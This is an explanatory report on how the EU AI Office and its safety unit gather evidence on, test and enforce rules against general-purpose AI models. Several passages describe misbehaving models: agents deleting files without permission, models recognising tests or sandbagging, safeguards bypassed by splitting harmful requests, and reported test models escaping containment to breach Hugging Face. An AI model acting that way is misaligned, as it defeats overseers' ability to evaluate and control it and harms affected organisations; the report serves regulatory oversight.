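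A downstream provider sees how a model behaves in daily use. It might notice, for example, that after an update the model has started to follow instructions hidden in customers' emails, and it could send the safety unit the exact inputs and outputs. But this complaint channel is not anonymous. The accused provider can get access to the file to defend itself, and the Commission keeps the personal data in it for ten years after closing the case. A small firm that depends on one model supplier would hesitate to complain about it.

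There is also a general complaints tool, which is not anonymous either. It excludes complaints about the duties of model providers, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*. It covers AI systems that the Office supervises, so at most it gives the safety unit an indirect hint about the model behind a chatbot.

### The scientific panel and its alerts

The scientific panel can formally warn the AI Office through a "qualified alert". According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may issue one if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk.

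An alert needs a simple majority of the panel's members, currently 31 of 60. Any member may start preparing one without a request from the Office, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). The same regulation provides payment only for tasks the Office has requested, so work on alerts that members start themselves is apparently unpaid.

The alert must identify the provider's point of contact, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons, according to ai-act-law.eu, a site that reproduces the Act. The panel doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous. If the panel needs information that only the provider has, the member in charge of the task can ask the Commission to request it, with the support of at least a third of the panel, or 20 members. The AI Office first decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and may refuse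 if it sees a risk to confidentiality or data security.

After an alert, the Commission may use its powers to assess the matter, once it has informed the AI Board. These powers include requesting documents and evaluating the model. The Commission does not have to use them, and it can use them without an alert.

Alerts were supposed to matter most in the year before the Commission gained its full powers in August 2026. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to rely on them during that period. But it did not appoint the panel that issues them until 1 June 2026, so nobody could issue an alert for the first ten of those twelve months.

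The regulation requires at least four-fifths of the panel's members to come from EU countries, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, with normally at least one from each country. Zenner (2025), in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, doubted that every small country had a suitable expert and argued that the panel needed people who had tested advanced models independently of the companies. The final list includes such people, among them Marius Hobbhahn and Adam Gleave, who each co-founded an organisation that evaluates models. It also includes Bengio and two others who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter.

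No qualified alert appears to have become public by early December 2026. The panel may still have issued one, because the regulation's publication requirement covers opinions and recommendations but does not mention alerts. So far, the panel's visible influence has come through ordinary advice. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel contributed questions to the Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic after a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents. The Office asked the companies for every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed since.

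### Can the unit trust what companies write about themselves?

The main weakness of this arrangement is that the supervised company produces most of the evidence. It defines the risk tiers, designs most of the tests, chooses the external evaluators and judges whether an event counts as a serious incident. A company that wants to release a model before its competitors has a reason to read an ambiguous result favourably. Even an honest company can miss a danger if its testers do not try hard enough.

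The usual reply is that the safety unit can check the documents against other evidence. Suppose a company states in its Model Report that a model failed in all 40 attempts to break into a mock hospital network, each limited to one hour. An employee then reports through the whistleblower tool that another team let the model run overnight and that it got in 6 times out of 40. The unit can ask for the logs of both tests. If the overnight test took place before release, the company will struggle to explain why it left out a result that it had promised to include. If it took place later, the unit can ask why the company did not update the report. An outside evaluator could also repeat the longer test on the released model.

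I'd call this reply convincing for models that are already on the market.

The unit's information is weaker for a model that a company uses only internally. The Code covers risks during development, but the Model Report is not due until release, outside evaluators may not have access yet, and there are no customers to notice a problem. The unit therefore depends largely on the framework, incident reports and employees willing to come forward.

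All of these channels also depend on somebody noticing the danger and reporting it. In July 2025 the chairs of the Code's safety chapter warned that it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to follow developments at the frontier of AI and assess what they meant for its work. They recommended a separate foresight team with a strong technical record that could look for new dangers before a company, employee or customer reported them.

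## How does a regulator test a model itself?

Documents, complaints and alerts can help the safety unit decide what to investigate, but they often don't show what a model can do. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can test the model itself or appoint outside experts to do it, and the provider must give them access. The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission's enforcement powers had begun eight days earlier.

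### The two grounds for an evaluation

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Office may evaluate a general-purpose model for one of two purposes:

- to assess whether the provider complies with the Act, if the information that the Commission has already requested is insufficient
- to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after a qualified alert from the scientific panel.

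The Commission can evaluate any general-purpose model for compliance, but it has to try formal requests for information first. It can evaluate systemic risks without making those requests, but the article allows this only for models with systemic risk. If a model is below the computation threshold, the Commission would probably have to designate it as having systemic risk before using this ground.

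In both cases the Office must first consult the AI Board, but it doesn't need the Board's approval. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards before asking for access. This could save the testers weeks of work, because the provider's engineers already know which tools and instructions get the best results from their model.

The request for access must state its legal basis, its purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for refusing. The Office needs Article 92 to get access that customers don't have, but presumably not to try out a public chatbot.

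### What the Commission can demand

The AI Act mentions only access through application programming interfaces (APIs, the channels through which other software sends requests to a model) and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The implementing regulation is more specific. The Commission may ask for:

- access through an API
- internal access
- the source code
- the model's weights
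- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while it runs.

The access may extend to everything the provider's own employees have, and the regulation doesn't limit it to that. The provider must also remove technical or other constraints that would materially impede the evaluation.

The Commission published a draft of these rules in March 2026 and took comments for four weeks. AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected to using employee access as the standard because it differs from company to company (PPC Land, 2026). It wanted the Commission to ask only for access that was "necessary and proportionate". The Actuarial Association of Europe's *Response to the European Commission Consultation on the Draft Implementing Regulation* (2026) made a similar request. The rules matter to actuaries because insurers and pension funds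 build on these models.

The final text requires the access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", which looks like a partial answer. The Commission would find it hard to justify demanding a model's weights just to check whether a chatbot refuses a list of harmful requests. AI & Partners also complained that a company could not contest the terms of access before it had to comply. The final rules on access still contain no procedure for doing so, though a company can ask for more time.

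The Commission's most unusual power is to require a provider to switch off any logging that could record the Commission's access, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. A company that could read the test questions in its logs might adjust its filters during the test or train its next model on the answers.

The actuaries pointed out that inspectors normally keep an audit trail. Without one, the Commission may struggle to prove what its testers did if the company later disputes the result. The draft regulation would have let the Commission order companies to "disable and remove" logging. The final version makes a small concession by letting it order them only to disable logging. The obvious remedy is for the Commission's testers to keep their own complete log, which the regulation neither requires nor prevents, but the company would then have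 to trust the regulator's record.

### Outside experts

The Commission can find outside experts in three ways. It can publish an open call, and may use the replies to set up a standing list from which it can later pick people without a new selection. It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. Or it can hire experts through a procurement procedure under the EU's financial rules.

When the Commission assesses an expert's independence, it must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with a provider. It must also consider whether the expert has carried out evaluations for the Commission before. Finally, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with the provider under test or any other provider, going back at least 12 months before the evaluation. The draft set this period at exactly 12 months and, according to PPC Land, covered only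 contracts with the provider under test.

Uuk (2026) of the Future of Life Institute, in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, considered the criteria weak by the standards of other EU bodies. The European Medicines Agency bars experts who worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years, and the European Food Safety Authority requires its experts to declare their interests from the previous five. Uuk also noted that the draft ignored research funding, free computing time and seats on advisory boards, and didn't require experts to declare conflicts of interest.

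The Commission accepted some of this. Every appointed expert must now file the same kind of declaration of interest that the scientific panel already uses. The Commission did not adopt Uuk's proposal to bar experts from joining a provider for 12 months after an evaluation. The independence criteria also remain factors for the Commission to weigh, so an expert who did paid testing for one developer ten months ago could in principle evaluate a competitor's model.

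Few people are good at drawing dangerous abilities out of a model, and a stricter rule would presumably exclude many of them because they have worked for a developer. Uuk accepted this point and suggested admitting experts regardless of past ties until August 2028, then applying stricter limits, although no expert should have current ties to a provider.

Experts must keep what they learn confidential and maintain adequate security. The provider may object to an expert if it gives reasons, and the Commission may end the appointment if there is serious doubt about the expert's independence. The actuaries also wanted guidance on competence to ensure that the experts included people with strong statistical skills. The regulation leaves the selection criteria to each call for experts.

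### An evaluation step by step

The regulation doesn't prescribe a method. The steps below reflect common practice among people who test models. Take a provider like the one in the risk-tier example, which claims that its model cannot break into a small company's network without human help. A regulator who doubts this might proceed as follows:

1. State the risk as a claim that a test could disprove. "The model cannot break into a typical small company's network" is such a claim, and "the model is safe" is not.
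2. Build a threat model, which describes who would cause the harm, with what resources and by what route. Here it might be a criminal group with little technical skill, 5,000 euros and a month to spare. The testers would ask which step of a break-in usually defeats such groups, because help with that step matters most.
3. Choose the tasks. The testers build 20 mock company networks with different software and different flaws. They keep the networks secret, since a model that had seen the solutions during training would score too high.
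4. Elicit the model's full ability. The testers give it hacking tools, plenty of time and several kinds of instructions, and they use a version that doesn't refuse.
5. Run the tests and record the model version, the settings and every command. The mock networks need proper isolation from the internet, to avoid a repeat of the Hugging Face break-in.
6. Score the results. A run succeeds if the model retrieves a file that the testers planted on the administrator's computer. Someone should also read the records, because the model may have failed when a tool crashed or succeeded through a shortcut that no real network would offer.
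7. Compare the score with a baseline, such as an earlier model or a person without AI.
8. Report the uncertainty.

Suppose the model breaks into 8 of the 20 networks. If the company's previous model broke into 7 and had been on sale for a year without any known harm, the new one probably changes little. If the previous model broke into none, and beginners with only a search engine broke into one, the regulator has much more reason to worry. When the danger is that a person will use the model for advice, testers can run an uplift study, in which one group attempts a task with the model and a similar group attempts it without the model.

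Eight out of 20 is 40 per cent, but with so few networks the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 22 to 61 per cent. With 80 successes on 200 networks, it would narrow to between 33 and 47 per cent. Running the model ten times on each of the 20 networks would give a less precise estimate than building 200, because runs on the same network tend to succeed or fail together.

How much this matters depends on the claim. The provider said the model could not do the task at all, so eight successes refute that claim whatever the exact rate. If the provider had defined its higher tier as a success rate above 50 per cent, the test on 20 networks would not settle whether the model belonged in that tier.

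*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) reports that the third draft of the Code of Practice listed three qualities an evaluation should have. An evaluation has internal validity if it measures accurately in the test setting, and external validity if the result carries over to the real world. It is reproducible if the same inputs and conditions give consistent results. Tests on the mock networks might be internally valid and reproducible but still lack external validity, for instance if the networks had no employee who might notice the intruder.

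### What each kind of access allows testers to conclude

| Access | What testers can do | What they can find out |
|---|---|---|
| API to the released version | Send requests as a customer would | Whether users can get harmful results despite the safeguards |
| Internal version with fewer safeguards | Test without refusals or filters | What the underlying model can do |
| Source code | Read the filters and the software around the model | Whether the safeguards work as the provider describes |
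| Weights | Train the model further and examine its internal activity | What a thief could do with the model, and whether it has hidden abilities |
| Hosting infrastructure | Check which version is running and who can reach it | Whether customers use the same model, and how well the provider protects it |
| System state | Pause an agent, change what it sees, and let it continue | Whether its behaviour depends on a particular cue |

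Getting a model to do something dangerous through the API is strong evidence of a risk, because if the testers can get working attack code out of the public product, other people can too. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, since it might instead have refused, run into a filter or underperformed on purpose.

More access lets the testers rule out these explanations one at a time. Suppose the model fails all 40 attempts through the API and fails them again with its safeguards removed. The testers then use the weights to train it briefly on a few dozen solved break-ins, and it succeeds on 12 of 40 new ones. Such brief training probably brought out an ability that the earlier tests had missed, rather than teaching the model to hack from scratch.

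Charnock and colleagues (2026), whom Uuk cites, found that outside evaluators typically have only API-level access to a model and cannot examine its internals. Uuk also cites the research organisation METR, which tested OpenAI's o3 model in 2025. METR warned that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging by the model" and that it lacked information needed to interpret the results. In Uuk's view, nobody could have detected such deliberate underperformance without seeing the model's internal reasoning.

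Uuk wanted the regulation to state that the Commission can test a model both with and without its safeguards. The final text doesn't mention this, but its ban on constraints that impede an evaluation would probably stop a provider from offering only the public version. He also asked for evaluation periods that match a model's complexity and risk. The regulation sets no minimum period, so the Commission will have to allow enough time in each decision.

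However, a copy of the weights on a Commission server would be an attractive target for thieves. It would often be safer to test on the provider's own machines, with logging switched off, and to ask for a copy only if the evaluation cannot work without one.

### Rare behaviour

A test of ability may need only one clear success. It is harder to measure how often a model does something it shouldn't. Suppose a programming agent deletes a customer's files without permission in 1 per cent of runs. With the formula from the Model Report samples, the chance of seeing this at least once in independent runs is

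1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63 per cent for 100 runs, and

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 per cent for 300 runs.

So a team that stops after 100 runs has a 37 per cent chance of missing the problem entirely.

The regulator usually faces the reverse question of how high the true rate could still be when testers have seen no deletions in 100 runs. The usual approach is to find the rate, *p*, at which a clean result would occur only 5 per cent of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)^100 = 0.05 gives about 3 per cent. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the upper limit at roughly 3 divided by *n* after *n* runs without an event.

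| Runs without an event | Highest plausible rate | Events in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | about 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | 100 |

The true rate may be far lower, or zero. But a model that passes 100 runs could still make 30,000 deletions in a million uses, and a popular model could reach a million uses within hours. To show that the rate is at most one in a million, the testers would need about three million clean runs.

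These figures also show why the regulation allows the Commission to set minimum requirements for throughput, the number of requests a model handles in a given time. If each run needs 100 requests, 30,000 runs need three million. That would take almost seven months at 10 requests a minute, and about two days at 1,000.

Testers will probably find a fault sooner if they test situations where it is likely, for example by giving the agent a full disk and an impatient user. The rate they measure, however, will not be the rate in ordinary use. If a behaviour is so harmful that even one case in a million uses would be unacceptable, counting the test runs in which it doesn't occur cannot be the main evidence. The regulator would do better to test whether the model is capable of the behaviour and whether anything would stop it.

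### When a model recognises the test

The calculation above assumes that the model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. But a model may detect signs of a test, such as a company with no history or a password file that is implausibly easy to find, and behave better than usual.

Suppose the agent's true rate of unauthorised deletions is 1 per cent, but it recognises nine tests in ten and makes no unauthorised deletions in those. The rate in testing will then be only 0.1 per cent, and 300 runs will have a 26 per cent chance of catching the problem instead of the 95 per cent the testers expected. If the agent recognises every test, adding more runs won't reveal the problem.

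The same problem affects tests of ability, where it leads to sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. In both cases, it weakens reassuring results as evidence much more than alarming ones. A model that deletes files when it believes someone is checking is unlikely to be more careful when it believes nobody is.

Testers can make the tasks more realistic, for example by copying the clutter of a real company's files. They can read the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. If they can change the state of the system, they can run the same task with and without an obvious sign of a test and compare the results. A large difference would be a bad sign, but a small difference or none wouldn't prove much, since the model might have recognised both versions as tests.

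### How good are the existing tests?

The safety unit can take some of its tests from the many public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a common scoring method. Vanschoren reviewed the safety benchmarks in a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. His study is one of six from a pool of 15 outside experts that the Centre assembled with the AI Office, and it represents his view, not the Commission's.

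His main finding is that benchmarks for general ability are fairly mature and those for safety are not. One survey he cites covers 144 safety evaluations, but many of them test something very narrow, and many include questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. Coverage is also uneven:

- Cybersecurity is the most mature area, with tests for offensive skills and for resistance to hidden instructions.
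- For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, several efforts are under way.
- Tests for harmful manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage.

Even imperfect benchmarks can expose problems. On AILuminate, a set of tests from the industry consortium MLCommons that covers 12 kinds of hazard, many models had a failure rate above 10 per cent. But benchmarks become less useful as models improve. For loss of control, Vanschoren pointed to METR's measure of the length of task that an AI agent can complete on its own half the time. By May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models had already reached that level.

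Vanschoren suggests that authorities review safety benchmarks about every six months and use red-teaming to find what fixed tests miss. He proposes first screening all general-purpose models cheaply for general ability and for signs of manipulation or loss of control. Models would undergo expensive tests for specific dangers only if they were more capable, showed warning signs or were meant for high-risk uses.

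This seems a sensible way for a small unit to divide its time, but a model with modest general ability and dangerous skill in one field, such as chemistry, might pass the first screening. Vanschoren makes an exception for models that developers design for sensitive fields, but a model can also pick up such a skill without anyone intending it. He mainly wanted to help the Commission decide which models carry systemic risk, so he says less about how to investigate a model already under suspicion.

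### What the AI Office has bought

The AI Office has turned to contractors for much of its testing equipment. In spring 2025 the Commission opened a tender called "Technical Assistance for AI Safety", worth 9,080,000 euros according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) rounds this to 9 million. The tender has six lots. Their budgets in the table come from a forum post, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, so they are less certain than the total.

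| Lot | Subject | Reported budget | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million | Consortium led by FAR.AI |
| 2 | Cyber offence | €2 million | Not confirmed |
| 3 | Loss of control | €1.8 million | Not confirmed |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | Lead not confirmed; FAR.AI is a subcontractor |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks | Not confirmed | Technopolis Group and partners |
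| 6 | Software and methods for testing AI agents | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

If these figures are right, about 2.3 million euros remain for the last two lots together.

The contractors for the five risk lots have similar tasks, according to *Belgija*, a Lithuanian reprint of the European Commission's tender notice. They hold workshops with the AI Office to produce risk models, scenarios and thresholds. They then develop new evaluation tools that are private to the Commission, and fit existing public tests into the same framework. They also write a standard procedure and a reporting template, brief the Office regularly on new developments, and run complex evaluations on demand, including red-teaming and uplift studies. The sixth lot pays for the software, cloud support and methods needed to test AI agents on long tasks.

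The private tools are probably the most valuable part, because developers cannot train their models on them, deliberately or by accident. The tools lose this advantage if they leak, so the contractors' security matters almost as much as their technical skill.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, leads the consortium for lot 1, with SecureBio covering biological threats and SaferAI covering risk modelling. The subcontractors are GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp. The work will take three years and includes assessments of the most advanced models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). SecureBio (2026) described the job as its second major government contract for biological evaluations, after one from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

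The AI Office chose Technopolis Group, a consultancy that had already helped it prepare the Code of Practice, for its project on sociotechnical risks, which arise from the way people and institutions use the technology. Technopolis's partners include the Dutch research organisation TNO and academics from Leiden and Oxford, and the project runs until the end of 2028, according to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office*.

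The field is small, so some people have several roles in it. Adam Gleave, for example, is on the scientific panel and co-founded FAR.AI. This isn't improper in itself, but it makes the declarations of interest important.

### Has the Office used the power yet?

It is unclear whether the AI Office has begun an evaluation under Article 92. Its known steps since August 2026 are requests for information, including to OpenAI and Anthropic. If the answers are insufficient, the Office could test the models to check compliance. It could also investigate their systemic risks without waiting for the answers.

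Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation requires the Office to announce an evaluation or publish the results. Uuk had asked for published summaries, without trade secrets, so that journalists, researchers and the European Parliament could see whether anyone had tested the most capable models and what the results were. The Commission left this out of the final text, so an evaluation could take place without anyone outside the Commission, its advisers and the company knowing.

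## How does a technical finding become a binding decision?

A test result has no legal force by itself. To turn one into an order or a fine, the Commission has to follow a procedure set out mostly in Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the AI Act and in the implementing regulation that also governs evaluations. The company can then challenge the decision before the EU courts in Luxembourg. Its lawyers will look for weaknesses in every step, so the safety unit needs evidence that convinces judges as well as engineers.

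In the earlier example of the model that can write attack code, the provider reported that 2 out of 200 attempts got past the safeguards. The Office's testers got past them in 30 out of 200 attempts by splitting harmful tasks into innocent-looking requests.

### Dialogue

A case will normally start with a conversation. According to the American law firm Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office has described "technical compliance dialogues" as its preferred initial tool and expects them to continue, perhaps more intensively, now that it has formal powers. The Act also lets the Office start a "structured dialogue" before it requests information, access to a model or corrective measures.

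Dialogue is quick: an engineer might learn in one call how the company chose its 200 attempts. Since the Office decides nothing at this stage, a court has little to annul. But if someone at the Office tells the company that its test looks adequate, the company may later argue that it relied on this assurance. The technical staff should therefore keep a record of what they asked and avoid giving verdicts.

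### The request for information

Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission may request the documents that providers must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and any additional information necessary to assess whether the provider complies. The request must state:

- its legal basis and purpose
- what information the Commission requires
- the deadline
- the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

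The provider "shall supply" the information. Its lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for any errors.

The unit needs technical staff to write good questions. A company can answer "Describe your safeguards against cyber misuse" with marketing material. It will find it harder to evade a request for the logs of all 200 attempts, the model version, the filter settings and the time allowed for each attempt. A precise question also makes a false answer easier to prove. The company could argue in court that a question was too vague or unrelated to its duties, so the unit should be able to name the duty behind each question.

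### Evaluation and corrective measures

If the answers are insufficient, the Office can test the model under Article 92. The company might later dispute that its answers were insufficient, or claim that the Office demanded more access than the test required. The Office could respond to either objection more easily if the testers had written a short note beforehand on what the answers left open and why they needed each kind of access.

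The company might also dispute the result. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 11 to 21 per cent for 30 successes in 200 independent attempts, and about 0.3 to 3.6 per cent for the company's own 2 in 200. These ranges are so far apart that chance is a poor explanation for the difference. The company would do better to argue that nobody could have expected it to test for split requests. To answer this, the testers would have to show when the trick became known, for instance by citing research published before the model's release.

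The Commission can then request measures from the provider "where necessary and appropriate", under the European Commission's *Article 93*. It may ask the provider to:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the EU representative that foreign providers need
- mitigate a systemic risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern"
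- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The first item in Article 93's list leaves out Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk, so the Commission apparently has to evaluate a model before it can make the provider reduce such a risk. The evaluation is then a legal condition for the measure, and a court that found the evaluation unsound could annul the measure. Article 93 doesn't require an evaluation before a recall, but the Commission would struggle to justify such a drastic step without one.

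Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that fails to carry out a requested measure, so the word "request" is a little misleading. The measure also has to be proportionate, which is partly a technical question. If the testers add a filter that reads the whole conversation instead of single messages, and successful attacks fall from 30 to 4, a recall would look excessive. A recall would also achieve little once thousands of people have downloaded a model's weights.

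A provider of a model with systemic risk can avoid an imposed measure by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission may make these binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The safety unit would have to make sure that someone can check the commitments. A promise to keep the failure rate below 3 per cent on new attacks that the Office chooses every quarter would be much better than "We will improve our filter", which is almost worthless. A company is unlikely to sue over a promise it offered itself, so accepting commitments is probably the Commission's safest option legally.

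### Interim measures

In urgent cases, the implementing regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. The Commission must make a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach. The urgency must come from a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest covered by the Act.

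Suppose the attack-code model is sold only to vetted security companies, and its provider plans to open it to everyone on Friday. On Monday the testers discover that it can disable a widely used brand of hospital equipment. They would have four days to show that the attack works and that the damage would be serious and hard to undo after Friday. A few clean, repeatable demonstrations would matter more than an exact success rate.

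Even when a model has a dangerous ability, the lawyers have to name a duty that the company appears to have breached, such as the duty to mitigate systemic risks. Mitigation measures under Article 93 require no breach, but they do require an evaluation, which may take too long.

Interim measures are probably the part of the procedure most open to legal challenge. Articles 91 to 93 don't mention them. The Commission introduced them in an implementing regulation, under powers to set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to fines. A company could argue that these powers don't cover blocking a product. The regulation also sets no maximum duration for interim measures and doesn't provide for a hearing beforehand. The Commission could still win, but it would be wise to choose a very clear case for the first attempt.

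### Proceedings and the right to reply

Before fining a company, the Commission opens proceedings and sends the company preliminary findings that set out the suspected breach. The Commission can use its other powers earlier.

The technical staff now have to connect each result to a legal duty. To turn the result "The safeguards failed in 15 per cent of attempts" into a finding, they would add that split requests were a well-known method of attack, that the company did not test for them, and that it therefore failed to assess the risk properly under Article 55. If the regulator based its final decision on a test it had left out of the preliminary findings, the company could argue that it never had a chance to respond.

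The company gets at least 21 days to send written observations, and can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline. According to the European Commission's implementing regulation, the observations may fill up to 50 pages of 4,700 characters each. Annexes that contain only evidence don't count toward this limit, as long as they are proportionate. The company might use them to submit its own tests, and the safety unit would have to find out why the results differ from its own.

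The company can also see the Commission's file, but only after it receives the preliminary findings. It gets every document the findings mention, with business secrets blacked out. In principle, a small number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can read the documents on file without redactions. The company must name them in advance, they cannot be its employees, and they may not pass on what they read. No one gets access to internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board or the scientific panel.

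If the Commission treats the testers' private attacks as internal documents, the company will complain that it cannot check the result, but if the Commission discloses them, the testers may have to write new ones. A sensible compromise might be to let the outside experts examine a sample at the Commission's premises, where the regulation already allows disclosure.

If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the case by decision. It can reopen the case if, for example, the company gave misleading information, the company breaks binding commitments, or the model's systemic risks change significantly.

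The Commission must impose a fine within five years of the conduct or, if the conduct continued, within five years of when it ended. Each request for information, request for access, invitation to a structured dialogue or opening of proceedings restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. Time spent in court doesn't count. A safety unit that takes a year over a difficult evaluation is therefore unlikely to lose a case by running out of time.

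### How large can a fine be?

The Commission can fine a provider that breached the Act intentionally or negligently. The amount depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, according to Mondaq, which republishes law-firm articles. Technical staff can help gather evidence on each of these points. They may find in internal test logs that the company's engineers saw the filter fail before release, and they can tell from the version history how long the weak filter stayed in use.

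The maximum is the higher of 15 million euros and 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover:

maximum fine = max(€15 million, 0.03 × turnover)

| Worldwide annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million | 7.5% |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3% |

The two limits are equal at a turnover of 500 million euros. Below that, the fixed amount applies and can be a heavier burden relative to the company's size.

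The same ceiling applies to companies that ignore a request for information, give a misleading answer or obstruct an evaluation. In theory, the larger provider could therefore be fined up to 600 million euros for one misleading answer. But the fine has to be proportionate, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

### The first requests, August 2026

The Commission first used these powers in late August 2026, when it sent two sets of questions. Virkkunen described both in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (26 August).

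One set went to some developers of the "most advanced" models, whom she didn't name. It covered how they protect their models and physical infrastructure, above all against theft by people or by an AI. It also covered how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor how a model is used after release. These are mostly questions for the safety unit's specialists, although the Commission hasn't said which unit wrote them.

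The other set of letters concerned copyright and went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not responded to informal questions on the subject. Checking whether a summary exists takes no testing, so the Commission could send these letters quickly and in large numbers.

Sources disagree about the date of the letters. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, gives Monday 24 August. The article on Mondaq gives 29 August, which must be wrong for at least the first letters, because Virkkunen said in the interview of 26 August that the Commission had used its powers that week. The Commission confirmed the requests at its midday briefing on 1 September, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

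It is also unclear whether companies had to answer. Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". For the AI systems that the Office supervises, a "simple request" is a legal term for one that companies don't have to answer, though the Commission can fine them if they answer falsely. Article 91, which applies to models, has no voluntary category and requires the provider to supply the information. Agence Europe reported that Virkkunen had also said earlier in the year that requests for information would "become mandatory" in August 2026.

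The first letters were therefore binding despite their title, but the Commission seems willing to give companies that don't reply a second chance. According to Euractiv, it sends them a new request, and they risk a fine if they ignore that one too.

### Does the Act cover a model that is still being tested?

The first serious dispute about the limits of these powers concerns the break-in at Hugging Face. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI said that models it was testing had escaped their isolated test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face had reported the intrusion the week before without knowing which model had caused it. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests.

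Officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about the rogue AI agent hacks before disclosing them publicly (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The officials left open whether they would follow up "more formally".

The case against applying the Act is fairly strong. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act's rules for models apply to providers that place them on the EU market. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before that point. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concluded that the break-in probably falls outside the Act's reporting duties because the test was internal and the affected model unreleased. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, also told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to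 the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

An anonymous Commission official gave Euronews a different view, saying that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The text of the Act doesn't clearly support the comparison, because the Act's coverage of a model depends on whether a company has placed it on the market, and a model that escapes during testing has not been sold.

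The Commission's better argument is that one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe, as the Digital SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* pointed out. OpenAI was therefore required to secure it and report serious incidents, and a test of a released model is hard to describe as testing before release. Article 55 also requires providers to assess systemic risks that arise from development.

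OpenAI could reply that the unreleased model did the damage, or that the tested version of GPT-5.6 Sol was very different from the public one. A court could hardly decide this without technical evidence, so the safety unit would need logs showing which model issued which commands, and a comparison of the two versions. The Commission's case would be much stronger if the released model found the way out of the sandbox than if that model only passed on messages.

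Timing is another obstacle, because the intrusion took place in mid-July and the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August. OpenAI could argue that a fine for the intrusion itself would be retroactive. The Commission would be safer basing a fine on any failure that continued into August, such as poor isolation of test environments for a model already on the market.

A request for information avoids some of these problems. OpenAI and Anthropic both have models on the EU market, so the Commission can ask how the companies secure those models without first proving that the Act covers the incidents.

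### What the Commission did next

The Commission has taken this more cautious route. In September a spokesman said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German technology site Heise. The Commission also said it was building its own secure test environments and was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them.

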